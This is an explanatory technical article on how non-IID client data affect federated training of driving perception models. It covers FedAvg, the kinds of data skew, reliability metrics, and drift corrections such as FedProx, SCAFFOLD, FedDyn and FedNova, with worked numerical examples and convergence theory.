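# Non-IID Client Data in Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving and Its Effect on Perception Reliability

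## How a fleet trains a shared perception model, and what non-IID data means

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without any of them sharing that data. Each party, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changed model to a central server, which merges the copies into one. In autonomous driving, a client may be a single car, a carmaker's fleet, or a data centre with one country's recordings. The model is usually a perception model, which turns signals from cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the road.

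Data are IID, or "independent and identically distributed", when every example is drawn independently from the same source. Fleet data are non-IID because clients record different roads. For example, one car may drive mostly on motorways while a bus circles a city centre. Non-IID data can slow training and can also leave the finished model weak in particular situations, such as detecting pedestrians at night. Only the second effect bears directly on safety.

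### What the perception model does

Driving perception relies largely on two tasks. In object detection, the model draws a box around each car, pedestrian or cyclist and gives the box a class and a confidence score. In semantic segmentation, it assigns a class to every pixel, so it also covers things without a natural box, such as road surface, pavement and vegetation. A car needs this, according to *FedDrive* (Fantauzzo, Fanì and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for federated segmentation in driving, because it must establish whether an obstruction or a pedestrian lies ahead before deciding whether to slow down or accelerate. If the model misses a pedestrian, the car may not take that person into account when it decides.

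### Why the recordings stay apart

Perception models are usually trained centrally. Cars record data, the recordings go to one hub, and a supercomputer there trains the model, according to *Federated Fleet Learning*, AI Sweden's page on a project with Volvo Cars and the driving-software company Zenseact that ran from January 2023 to March 2026. *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Cherukuri, Sha and Huang, 2025) lists good accuracy, fast convergence and a simpler process as advantages of central training, so a carmaker needs a reason to train any other way.

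One reason is the volume of data each car produces, though estimates differ at least tenfold. *Federated Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Chellapandi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gives 20 to 40 terabytes per vehicle per day, while the same group's shorter survey, *A Survey of Federated Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2023), gives one to two terabytes. Even the lower figure is a lot to send over a mobile network from every car, every day.

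Privacy law, including restrictions on transferring data between countries, is another. The European Data Protection Board tells designers to keep users in control of their data and to prefer processing inside the vehicle, according to EDPB (2026), a summary of its guidelines on connected vehicles. Cameras and other sensors also capture the behaviour of people outside the car, as the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, points out in *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Connected Cars Focus on Data Protection by Design*.

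Companies may also be unwilling to share data. Robohub's *Why companies don't share AV crash data* reports on interviews in which employees of autonomous-vehicle companies regarded safety knowledge as private and as a competitive edge. Crash data also reveal how a company's models and infrastructure work.

Federated learning avoids transferring raw data, but model updates still carry traces of the examples behind them. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data*, Yuca, Internò and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which clients share their models along with a matrix showing how strongly each parameter reacted to the local data. A malicious server could use that matrix to infer which traffic-sign classes a client held, with 50% to 84% accuracy. Because signs such as school crossings and animal warnings indicate the surroundings, the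 leak reveals what kinds of places a car drives through. Clients share the matrix to help with non-IID data, but doing so increases the privacy risk.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed at Google with phones in mind. Training proceeds in rounds. In round $t$:

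1. The server picks a set of clients $S_t$, usually a random fraction of those available.
2. It sends each of them the current global model, a long list of numbers (the weights) written $w_t$.
3. Each selected client $k$ trains that model on its own $n_k$ examples for a few passes and obtains new weights $w_{t+1}^k$.
4. The clients send their weights to the server. The images stay where they are.
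5. The server averages the weights, counting each client in proportion to its data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n_{S_t} = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k .$$

The result is the global model for the next round. (McMahan and colleagues print the sum over all clients, although only the selected ones train. Fantauzzo and colleagues restrict it to the selected ones, as here.)

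Suppose three cars have 600, 300 and 100 labelled images, so their shares in the average are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A network weight starts the round at 1.0, and local training moves it to 1.4 in the first car, 1.2 in the second and 0.2 in the third. The new global value is 0.84 + 0.36 + 0.02 = 1.22. If the third car is the only one that drives in the city at night, the weight increases in the global model even though training on that car's images reduced it sharply.

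This is not yet a fault of federated learning. Training on the pooled images would also give the third car's images a tenth of the influence. In fact, if every client takes part and each takes exactly one gradient step on all its data, the two procedures coincide. Write $F_k(w)$ for the average loss on client $k$'s data, $n$ for the total number of examples and $f(w) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w)$ for the loss on everything. Averaging the one-step models with learning rate $\eta$ gives

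$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\bigl(w_t - \eta \nabla F_k(w_t)\bigr) = w_t - \eta \nabla f(w_t),$$

which is precisely a step on the pooled data, however different the clients are. (Layers such as batch normalisation, which compute statistics from whatever images are at hand, break the identity.) But a round with one step in it wastes communication, so FedAvg has clients take many. A client that makes $E$ passes over its data in batches of $B$ takes $E n_k / B$ steps. With five passes and batches of ten, the car with 600 images takes 300 steps before anyone averages anything, and the car with 100 takes 50. From the second step on, each client computes its gradients at a different point, and the local models head for their own optima, an effect called client drift.

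Neural networks are not linear, so averaging two good ones can produce a useless model. McMahan and colleagues tested this by training two models to recognize handwritten digits, each on a separate sample of 600 images. When the models started from different random weights, their average performed badly. When they started from the same weights, their average had a much lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. Step 5 therefore depends on step 2 above, in which everyone receives the same model. The two samples in this test were IID, though, unlike a fleet's data. McMahan and colleagues define data as IID when each $F_k$ equals $f$ in expectation. In the non-IID setting, $F_k$ "could be an arbitrarily bad approximation to" $f$.

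Step 3 also assumes that the cars have labelled data. McMahan and colleagues thought federated learning ideal for tasks where ordinary use supplies the labels, as when someone typing on a phone supplies the correct next word. Driving does not supply boxes around pedestrians in this way. In AI Sweden's *Towards Federated Fleet Learning Leveraging Unannotated Data*, two master's students who worked at Zenseact point out that many driving studies assume plentiful labels on the cars, although the data there are largely unlabelled. They used semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, and labels that the vehicle generates itself. Most FedAvg experiments on perception avoid the problem by dividing up a public dataset that people have already annotated.

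### Many vehicles, or a few data centres

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), the field's standard survey, distinguishes two kinds of federated learning, cross-device and cross-silo.

A cross-device federation can have up to $10^{10}$ small clients. The server reaches only a fraction of them at any time, and typically 5% or more of those taking part in a round drop out. Rough figures for phones are 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds per model, with most devices taking part once or never. Cars also move while they train. *FLAD (2025)*, a system for federated training of driving models, is motivated by the problem that vehicles leave network coverage before they finish a round, so the set of available clients keeps changing.

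In a cross-silo federation there are typically 2 to 100 clients, each an organisation or a data centre, and nearly always online. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* describes an extreme case with two clients, "each with a massive volume of data". (NVIDIA's system passes the model from one client to the next in turn and does not average, so it is not FedAvg in the strict sense.)

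The difference affects the choice of method for non-IID data. Some methods have each client store a correction from one round to the next. A data centre can do that easily, but a car that takes part once has no later round in which to use the correction. Avent and colleagues conclude that very large federations need algorithms that don't require clients to store information between rounds.

Whether the client is a car or a national data centre also changes what "non-IID" refers to. One car records a narrow range of data, such as one commute in one climate with one set of sensors. A national data centre holds data from many cities and all seasons, so much of that variation is already within each client, and the remaining differences between clients are mostly national, such as road signs or driving rules. An experiment with a hundred simulated cars can therefore be of little use for predicting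 the results of one with two simulated countries, even if both use the same algorithm.

### Four ways in which clients differ

Let $x$ be an input, such as an image, and $y$ its correct label. Client $k$ draws its examples from a distribution $P_k(x, y)$, which factors in two ways:

$$P_k(x,y) = P_k(y \mid x)\,P_k(x) = P_k(x \mid y)\,P_k(y).$$

$P(x)$ is the distribution of images, $P(y)$ is the distribution of classes, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the distribution of labels for a given image. Avent and colleagues classify non-IID data by the factor that differs between clients.

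**Label skew** means that the class proportions $P_k(y)$ differ between clients. Yuca and colleagues give the example of cars on highways, trucks on mountain and rural roads, and buses in cities, which encounter different mixtures of traffic signs. Pedestrian labels are also skewed, because pedestrians are common around the city buses and nearly absent around the highway cars.

**Feature skew** means that $P_k(x)$ differs between clients while the correct label for any given image stays the same. A pedestrian is still labeled a pedestrian in snow or in sunshine. Fantauzzo and colleagues contrast a car in Northern Europe, whose images often contain snow, with one on a southern coast. Differences in sensor type and placement between cars also cause feature skew. Avent and colleagues list a separate case in which $P_k(x \mid y)$ differs, so that one class looks different from place to place.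 Fantauzzo and colleagues include this case in feature skew, which suits driving better because the two nearly always occur together.

**Quantity skew** is variation in $n_k$, the number of training examples each client holds, rather than in the data distributions. A taxi on the road for sixteen hours a day collects far more data than a car driven only at weekends, so FedAvg gives its update proportionally more weight.

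**Concept shift** means that $P_k(y \mid x)$ differs between clients, so the correct label for the same image depends on the client. Traffic-sign systems are not fully standardised across countries, as Yuca and colleagues note, so similar signs can require different classes. Differences in annotation rules also cause concept shift, but less visibly. If one company's annotators label a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian and another's label the same person as a cyclist, no single model can match both sets of labels.

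Concept shift, the last case, may require personalisation, in which all or part of the model differs between clients. Under pure feature skew, a single global model can in principle represent the one correct mapping from image to label.

These types of skew can overlap, because a difference in class proportions alone can also change $P(y \mid x)$. Suppose a pedestrian and a roadside post are equally likely to appear as a dim upright shape. In a city with four pedestrians to every post, the shape is a pedestrian with probability 0.8. On a motorway with nine posts to every pedestrian, the probability is 0.1. This hardly matters when images are clear. When they are ambiguous, as at night, in rain and at long range, label skew acts like a mild concept shift, and a model that averages over city and motorway will report too few pedestrians in the city.

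Real fleets mix all of these, and the mixture shifts over time. Avent and colleagues describe the data as sampled in two steps, first drawing a client from the distribution of available clients, then drawing an example from that client's data. Phones qualify for training mostly at night, when they are charging, so the phones available at any given hour are concentrated at certain longitudes. A fleet that trains only while parked and connected would have a similar bias. As of 2019, most experiments on artificial non-IID data had used label skew alone, because it is easy to produce by dividing the classes of an existing dataset unevenly among clients.

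### The metrics

*Recall* for a class is the share of its real objects that the model finds, and *precision* is the share of the model's detections of that class that are real. The two trade off, since lowering the confidence threshold finds more real pedestrians but also adds false detections. *Average precision* summarises this trade-off for one class as the area under the precision-recall curve. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough, commonly by at least 50%. Averaging over classes gives *mean average precision*, or mAP.

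Segmentation quality is measured by intersection over union (IoU). For each class, IoU is the number of pixels the model correctly assigned to that class, divided by the number that either the model or the annotator assigned to it. If 1,000 pixels show pedestrians and the model marks 900 as pedestrian, 800 of them correctly, the IoU is 800 / (1,000 + 900 − 800) ≈ 0.73. The mean over classes is called mIoU. Because IoU counts pixels, one pedestrian close to the camera can outweigh dozens in the distance.

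*Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success. Of 200 detections with a confidence of about 0.9, some 180 should be real objects. If only 140 are, the model is overconfident by 0.2. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts detections into $M$ confidence bins and averages the mismatch:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

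where $B_m$ is the set of detections in bin $m$, $N$ the number of all detections, and acc and conf the bin's success rate and average confidence. A planner that brakes only for detections above some confidence depends on this number as much as on recall.

Average performance can improve while performance on the case that matters gets worse. In the invented test below, two models try to detect 1,000 objects at the same confidence threshold.

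| Objects | Number | Found by model A | Found by model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars, day | 600 | 540 (90%) | 564 (94%) |
| Cars, night | 200 | 150 (75%) | 170 (85%) |
| Pedestrians, day | 150 | 120 (80%) | 123 (82%) |
| Pedestrians, night | 50 | 30 (60%) | 20 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 840 (84.0%) | 877 (87.7%) |

Model B finds 37 more objects than Model A, but cars dominate that count. Model B also scores higher when the classes are weighted equally, as in mAP and mIoU. Mean recall over the two classes rises from 80.6% to 81.6% because the gain on cars exceeds the loss on pedestrians. Pedestrian recall alone falls only from 75% to 71.5%. The larger loss is visible only when the results are split by both class and lighting. At night, Model B misses 30 of the 50 pedestrians, while Model A misses 20.

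### Convergence and reliability

Much of the federated-learning literature compares methods by communication rounds. McMahan and colleagues reported that FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than synchronised stochastic gradient descent, the standard in data centres. Rounds were the right thing to count because communication was their bottleneck, and the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy remains a natural measure of convergence. But if one method reaches 87% accuracy after 200 rounds and another after 400, that difference reflects how much communication training takes, and the resulting models may or may not perform differently at night.

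Reliability needs other measurements. Recall for each class, especially pedestrians and cyclists, shows which objects the model misses. Performance in the worst condition, rather than the average across conditions, shows where it misses them. Calibration shows whether the rest of the system can rely on the model's confidence scores. Tests in unseen domains show how the model performs outside its training conditions, where a domain is a set of driving conditions with its own distribution, such as one city in rain. Fantauzzo and colleagues formally define this last test as evaluating the model on a test client $s$ with $P_s(x) \neq P_k(x)$ for every training client $k$.

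A method that converges faster can also produce a more reliable model, because a fleet with a fixed number of training rounds may have to stop early, and performance in rare conditions is often the last to improve. Recall figures are needed to confirm this, since a curve of average accuracy against rounds is not enough evidence.

### Damage from splitting, and coverage gaps

A federated model can do badly in some condition either because no client has data for that condition or because the federated procedure made poor use of the data that exist. Comparing it with a pooled baseline, which is the same model trained centrally on all clients' data, distinguishes the two causes.

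Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that the pooled baseline detects 62% of pedestrians at night and the federated model detects 50%. Splitting the data across clients lowered detection by twelve points, which a better aggregation method might recover. In snow, the pooled baseline detects 35% and the federated model 33%, so splitting accounts for only two points. The rest of the shortfall arises because the fleet has never driven in snow. This is a coverage gap, meaning a condition or class that no client's training data contain. Changing how the weights are averaged cannot fill that gap, so a new aggregation method tested on this fleet in snow could recover only the two points lost to splitting.

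Situations missing from one client's data can be present in another's. NVIDIA cites rare situations that do not occur in every country as a reason for training across borders, and adds that the global model may handle them better without much change in overall metrics. Federated learning is most useful in these cases, but average scores are poorly suited to showing the benefit.

A shared model can have gaps even when the fleet has recorded the relevant data. Cars in a valley without mobile coverage may hold the only images of unlit mountain roads and never complete a training round. Unlabelled images contribute nothing to ordinary supervised training. These gaps have to be fixed by choosing clients differently or labelling the images, rather than by changing the averaging formula.

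Researchers can compute the pooled baseline when they simulate a fleet by splitting a public dataset. A real federation usually cannot, because whatever kept its data apart also prevents pooling it for a comparison. A company can usually compare the federated model only with the models that its clients train alone. Even if the federated model does better, that comparison doesn't show how much performance is lost by keeping the data split.

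## Client drift in theory, and the methods that correct it

When clients take more than one local step per round, FedAvg produces a different model from pooled training, and running more rounds does not remove the difference. A one-weight model shared by two clients is enough to show where the difference comes from and how much of it each standard correction removes.

### Two clients and one weight

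Give both clients the same amount of data and the losses

$$f_1(w) = \tfrac12 w^2, \qquad f_2(w) = 2(w-10)^2 .$$

Client 1's loss is lowest at $w = 0$ and client 2's at $w = 10$. Client 2's loss has four times the curvature, so it rises faster away from its optimum. The federation minimises the average $f = (f_1+f_2)/2$, whose gradient, $\tfrac12[w + 4(w-10)]$, is zero at $w = 8$, the point that pooled training would find. Client 1's loss there is 32 and client 2's is 8, for an average of 20.

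If FedAvg starts a round at 8 with a learning rate of 0.1, the two clients' initial gradients are 8 and −8. After one local step the clients hold 7.2 and 8.8, which average to 8, so averaging at this point would leave the global model unchanged. But client 2 is now much closer to its own optimum, and its gradient has shrunk to −4.8 while client 1's is still 7.2, so the next steps no longer cancel. After ten steps client 1 holds 2.79 and client 2 holds 9.99, and the server averages them to 6.39. This average is worse than the starting model, even though each client improved the model on its own data.

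In general, each local step multiplies client 1's weight by 0.9 and client 2's distance from 10 by 0.6. After $K$ steps the server's average is $\tfrac12[0.9^K w + 10 + 0.6^K(w-10)]$. The model stops changing when this equals $w$, which happens at

$$w_K = 10\,\frac{1-0.6^K}{(1-0.9^K)+(1-0.6^K)} .$$

The fixed point is 8 with one local step per round, 7.71 with two, and 6.04 with ten. As $K$ grows, it approaches 5, the midpoint between the two clients' optima, regardless of how steep their losses are. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) gave the standard analysis of this effect in *SCAFFOLD*. They call it client drift and credit Zhao and colleagues (2018) with first observing it in experiments. They explain that, with any number of clients, the server's update moves toward the mean of the clients' optima instead of the optimum of the mean loss.

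More rounds do not correct client drift. Starting from 0, FedAvg with ten local steps reaches 4.97, 5.85 and 6.01 in its first three rounds, while FedAvg with one local step reaches 2, 3.5 and 4.63. The one-step version overtakes in round five and converges to 8, but the ten-step version levels off at 6.04. Stopping after three rounds would therefore wrongly make the ten-step version look better.

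The average loss also hides differences between clients. Between 8 and 6.04, it rises by about a quarter, from 20 to 24.8. Client 2's loss nearly quadruples, from 8 to 31.3, while client 1's falls from 32 to 18.2. If client 2 were the car that drives in the city at night, a curve of the fleet's average loss would give little hint of how much its loss had risen.

A smaller learning rate reduces the bias. At 0.01, ten local steps settle at 7.78, but each round closes only 22% of the remaining distance, compared with 82% at 0.1. Karimireddy and colleagues describe this as the basic trade-off in FedAvg, where small steps can counter drift but slow training.

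The bias in this example arises because the clients approach their different optima at different rates. If client 2's loss were $\tfrac12(w-10)^2$, with the same curvature as client 1's, both clients would approach their optima at the same rate, and FedAvg would converge to the correct answer, 5, for any number of local steps. Neural network losses are not quadratic and their curvature changes during training, so the example shows the mechanism but does not estimate the size of the bias in a real detector.

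### FedProx: a penalty for leaving the global model

Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, proposed the simplest correction, FedProx. In round $t$ client $k$ minimises

$$F_k(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert w - w_t \rVert^2$$

in place of its own loss $F_k$. The added term, called a proximal term, grows as the local model moves away from the global model $w_t$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With $\lambda = 0$ and the same amount of local training at every client, FedProx is FedAvg.

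Suppose both clients in the example solve this problem exactly. Client 1 returns $\lambda w_t/(1+\lambda)$ and client 2 returns $(40+\lambda w_t)/(4+\lambda)$. Averaging them and looking for the point that reproduces itself gives

$$w = \frac{40(1+\lambda)}{8+5\lambda} .$$

Training settles at $w=6.15$ with a penalty weight of 1, at 7.59 with a weight of 10 and at 7.95 with a weight of 100. No finite weight reaches 8, because the penalty is zero at the start of a round, before any client has moved. At $w=8$ the clients' gradients are still 8 and −8, so both clients move away from it, and the penalty only limits how far they go.

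The stronger penalty also slows training. Each round closes 65% of the remaining distance with a weight of 1 and 19% with a weight of 10. FedAvg with a single local step at learning rate 0.1 closes 25% per round and ends in the right place, so in this example FedProx with a weight of 10 is slower and ends slightly off. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) similarly finds that when clients do unequal amounts of local work, a larger penalty reduces the bias without removing it and slows convergence.

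Li and colleagues report that FedProx improved test accuracy over FedAvg by an average of 22 percentage points in a simulation where 90% of the selected devices lacked the time to finish their 20 passes over the data. FedAvg discarded those devices' work, whereas FedProx averaged in what they had completed. Accepting partial work helped even with FedProx's penalty set to zero, so the 22 points do not measure drift correction alone. When every device finished, the penalty still steadied training on non-IID data, although it could slow training on IID data. Accepting partial work may be the more useful change for cars, since a car may have to stop training when the driver needs it.

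The penalty weight is also hard to choose. Li and colleagues tried 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on five datasets, and the best value was 1 on three of them, 0.001 on another and 0.01 on the last. They suggest raising the weight by 0.1 during training when the loss rises and lowering it by 0.1 after five rounds of falling loss. When Karimireddy and colleagues kept the weight at 1 in a test on handwritten characters, FedProx was the slowest of the methods that use local training. They note that tuning could have improved its performance.

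*Fractional Order Federated Learning for Battery Electric Vehicle Energy Consumption Modeling* (Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent variant for vehicles that measures how jagged each client's loss is around the global model and applies a stronger penalty to clients with more jagged losses. The paper reports better accuracy and steadier training than strong federated baselines, particularly when few vehicles take part. Its task is predicting energy use, and the method also changes the local optimiser, so the result only suggests that this penalty might help with camera and lidar perception.

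### SCAFFOLD: subtracting each client's bias

Karimireddy and colleagues designed SCAFFOLD to remove the cause of drift. Each client $i$ stores a control variate $c_i$, an estimate of its own gradient, and the server stores $c$, the average of these estimates over all clients. Starting from the global model $x$, the client takes steps

$$y \leftarrow y - \eta\,\bigl(g_i(y) - c_i + c\bigr),$$

where $g_i$ is its gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate. The difference $c_i - c$ is the part of the client's gradient that the rest of the fleet does not share, and the update subtracts it. After $K$ steps the client replaces $c_i$ with the average gradient it computed during the round. It can work this out from how far it moved, without another pass over the data:

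$$c_i \leftarrow c_i - c + \frac{x-y}{K\eta} .$$

At $w = 8$ the correct control variates are $c_1 = 8$ and $c_2 = -8$, and their average is 0. Client 1's corrected gradient is $8 - 8 + 0 = 0$ and client 2's is $-8 + 8 + 0 = 0$. Neither client moves, however many local steps it takes, so 8 is a fixed point. In *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025), a later theoretical analysis, a client's ideal control variate is likewise its own gradient at the global optimum, apart from the sign convention.

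SCAFFOLD's control variates start at zero and have to be learned, so its first round is plain FedAvg. With the model starting at 0 and taking ten local steps per round, the first round reaches 4.97. The next three rounds reach 6.85, 7.57 and 7.84, each closing 62% of the remaining distance. SCAFFOLD moves about as fast as FedAvg at first and then continues past the point where FedAvg stops.

Too many local steps slow SCAFFOLD down even in this simple case. With 100 steps per round, it still moves toward 8 but reaches only 6.32 after ten rounds. The clients stop moving early in each round, at a point where their gradient equals the old correction. Most of the gradients they average therefore equal that correction, so the estimate barely changes.

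In the original SCAFFOLD experiments on handwritten characters, 100 clients held data sorted by label, and 20 of them trained in each round, making five passes over their own data. A logistic regression reached 50% accuracy in 152 rounds with SCAFFOLD and 428 with FedAvg. Training with one step per round took 317 rounds, so FedAvg's extra local steps slowed it down. SCAFFOLD's advantage was much smaller with a small two-layer neural network, which reached 80.1% accuracy after 1,000 rounds, compared with 78.7% for FedAvg. Karimireddy and colleagues called for far more extensive experiments before drawing conclusions about neural networks.

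### FedDyn, FedNova and server momentum

Acar, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning Based on Dynamic Regularization*, proposed FedDyn, which adds a memory to FedProx's penalty. Client $k$ stores the gradient $g_k$ at its last local solution and minimises

$$F_k(w) - \langle g_k, w\rangle + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w - w_t\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the penalty weight. It then updates $g_k$ by subtracting $\alpha$ times the distance it moved. The server averages the returned models and shifts the result by the average stored gradient divided by $\alpha$. At $w = 8$ the stored gradients are 8 and −8. Client 1 minimises $\tfrac12 w^2 - 8w + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}(w-8)^2$, whose minimum is at 8 for any $\alpha$, and client 2's problem has its minimum there too. The linear term cancels precisely the pull that FedProx leaves in place. The clients can solve their local problems exactly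 and the fixed point is still correct.

FedNova, the method of Wang and colleagues, corrects a different error. FedAvg counts the size of a client's dataset twice, because it weights clients by their data and clients with more data also take more local steps. They show that, for small learning rates, FedAvg minimises a surrogate loss in which client $i$ has a weight proportional to $p_i\tau_i$, where $p_i$ is its share of the data and $\tau_i$ its number of local steps. For the three cars with 600, 300 and 100 images, whose step counts are in the same proportion, the effective weights are 78%, 20% and 2%. If the car with 100 images is the only one that drives in the city at night, its influence falls to about a fifth of what pooled training would give it.

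FedNova divides each client's update by the number of local steps that client took, averages the results weighted by data share, and multiplies the average by a common number of steps. If client 1 in the two-client example has a faster computer and takes three steps for every one client 2 takes, then at a very small learning rate FedAvg settles at 5.71 and FedNova at 8. If both clients take ten steps, however, FedNova is identical to FedAvg, and both settle at 6.04 at a learning rate of 0.1.

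Wang and colleagues tested the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, divided among 16 clients whose local steps ranged from 16 to 408 per round. FedAvg reached 60.7% accuracy, FedProx 60.4% and FedNova 66.3%. Adding FedNova's normalisation to FedProx raised its accuracy to 69.9%.

Server momentum leaves the clients alone and changes how the server applies their updates. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, have the server keep a running sum of past updates,

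$$v \leftarrow \beta v + \Delta w, \qquad w \leftarrow w - v,$$

where $\Delta w$ is the round's averaged update, written as the amount to subtract, and $\beta$ sets how slowly old updates fade. If the model has stopped moving then $v = 0$, and therefore $\Delta w = 0$, which is FedAvg's own condition. Momentum consequently leaves the fixed point at 6.04.

Momentum does reduce the noise that comes from using only some clients in each round. In the example, a server at 8 would move to 2.79 if only client 1 reported, and to 9.99 if only client 2 did. Momentum averages such jumps over time. It also lets clients take smaller steps, which reduces drift, because the server makes up the lost speed. In the most skewed split of CIFAR-10 that Hsu and colleagues tried, accuracy rose from 30.1% to 76.9% with momentum, compared with 86.0% for central training. Tuning was harder when few clients reported,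 because the range of learning rates that worked shrank from about two orders of magnitude to one.

| Method in the two-client example | Settles at | Client 1's loss | Client 2's loss | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled training, or FedAvg with 1 step | 8 | 32 | 8 | 20 |
| FedAvg, 10 steps | 6.04 | 18.2 | 31.3 | 24.8 |
| FedAvg, unlimited steps | 5 | 12.5 | 50 | 31.3 |
| FedProx, weight 1, solved exactly | 6.15 | 18.9 | 29.6 | 24.3 |
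| FedProx, weight 10, solved exactly | 7.59 | 28.8 | 11.7 | 20.2 |
| SCAFFOLD, 10 steps | 8 | 32 | 8 | 20 |
| FedDyn, solved exactly | 8 | 32 | 8 | 20 |
| FedNova or server momentum, 10 steps each | 6.04 | 18.2 | 31.3 | 24.8 |

### The convergence theorems and their assumptions

Convergence theorems for these methods bound the number of rounds until the model comes within error $\epsilon$ of its target. Most depend on assumptions about smoothness, dissimilarity and participation.

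Smoothness means that a client's gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the weights move. For the two quadratic losses $L$ is 4, the larger curvature. Bounded dissimilarity limits how much client gradients may disagree. In the version of Karimireddy and colleagues, there are constants $G$ and $B$ such that, at every $w$,

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \lVert\nabla f_i(w)\rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\lVert\nabla f(w)\rVert^2 .$$

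In the example, $G$ must be at least 8, because at $w=8$ the average gradient is zero and each client's gradient has size 8. The participation assumption is that the server draws $S$ of the $N$ clients uniformly at random in each round.

For FedAvg, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, when every client's loss is also $\mu$-strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least $\mu$ everywhere), the number of rounds needed is, up to constants and logarithms,

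$$R \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu K S \epsilon} + \Bigl(1-\frac SN\Bigr)\frac{G^2}{\mu S\epsilon} + \frac{\sqrt L\,G}{\mu\sqrt\epsilon} + \frac{B^2 L}{\mu} .$$

The first term comes from gradient noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the second from sampling only some of the clients in each round, and the third from client drift. They also prove a lower bound. For some losses, FedAvg with two or more local steps still has an error of order $G^2/(\mu R^2)$ after $R$ rounds, even when all clients take part and compute exact gradients.

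This theorem is consistent with the fixed point at 6.04 because it allows the learning rate to shrink with the target error. FedAvg can get arbitrarily close to 8 with a low enough learning rate and enough rounds. Halving the remaining distance to 8 requires dividing $\epsilon$ by four, which doubles the drift term.

For SCAFFOLD the corresponding count is

$$R \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu K S\epsilon} + \frac{L}{\mu} + \frac NS ,$$

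with no $G$ or $B$ in it. Clients may differ as much as they like. What remains is $N/S$, the average number of rounds between one client's turns, because the control variates go stale in between. The proof asks for a learning rate that would be about 0.0002 in the example with ten steps, several hundred times smaller than the 0.1 that works there, so the conditions are sufficient and far from necessary on an easy problem.

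FedProx's theorem has a stricter requirement. Li and colleagues assume that the mean squared client gradient is at most $B^2$ times the squared average gradient, except close to a stationary point, where the average gradient is small. Suppose $w$ only needs to come within 0.4 of 8. At 7.6 the client gradients are 7.6 and −9.6 and the average gradient is −1, so $B^2$ is about 75. For convex losses solved exactly, the convergence guarantee then requires at least 300 clients per round and a penalty weight of about $6LB^2 = 1{,}800$. With that weight FedProx would settle at 7.997, but each round would close only 0.14% of the remaining distance, so halving it would take about 500 rounds. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not show FedProx to be better than distributed gradient descent without local training. *On Convergence of FedProx* (2022) criticizes the version of the assumption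 that has no exception near stationary points, because it forces all clients to share the same optimum, which would leave little reason to federate them. The paper looks for bounds that don't need the assumption.

Wang and colleagues also assume smoothness and bounded dissimilarity. Their bound for FedAvg contains, when clients take unequal numbers of steps, a term that does not shrink with more rounds. This term is proportional to the mismatch between the clients' data shares and their effective weights. FedNova sets that mismatch to zero.

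FedDyn's original theorem assumes no dissimilarity constant, but its strongest result, in which the error shrinks by a constant factor each round, requires every client's loss to be strongly convex. *Federated Optimization under Averaged Strong Convexity Assumption* (Dai and Yan, 2026) relaxes this requirement for both FedDyn and SCAFFOLD. Only the average loss needs to be strongly convex, and each client's loss may be flat in some directions. This is closer to a fleet, because a car with fewer examples than the model has parameters cannot determine them all from its own data. In linear regression, such a client's loss is always flat in some direction, although the clients together may determine every parameter. Dai and Yan prove that the error still shrinks by a constant factor each round under this weaker assumption, and that the number of rounds needed is of order $(L/\mu + N/S)\log(1/\epsilon)$.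 For SCAFFOLD, the result requires noise-free gradients. They also state that FedAvg typically ends near the minimiser without reaching it, and that FedProx may still miss it on strongly non-IID data.

### Why SCAFFOLD often fails to beat FedAvg in deep networks

For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, the theorems guarantee only that training reaches a point where the average gradient is small. Even that weaker guarantee assumes smoothness, and this assumption fails in practice according to *How Edge of Stability Hinders SCAFFOLD in Federated Optimization* (Khandelwal, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026).

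SCAFFOLD uses last round's gradients to predict this round's. The prediction error grows with the learning rate $\eta$, the number of local steps $K$ and the curvature $L$ of the loss, so the theory requires $\eta \le O(1/KL)$. This assumes that $L$ is fixed and that one can choose $\eta$ to suit it. But when gradient descent trains a neural network, the largest curvature, or sharpness, tends to rise to about $2/\eta$ and hover there, a behaviour known as the edge of stability. Lowering the learning rate therefore raises the curvature, and the condition still isn't met.

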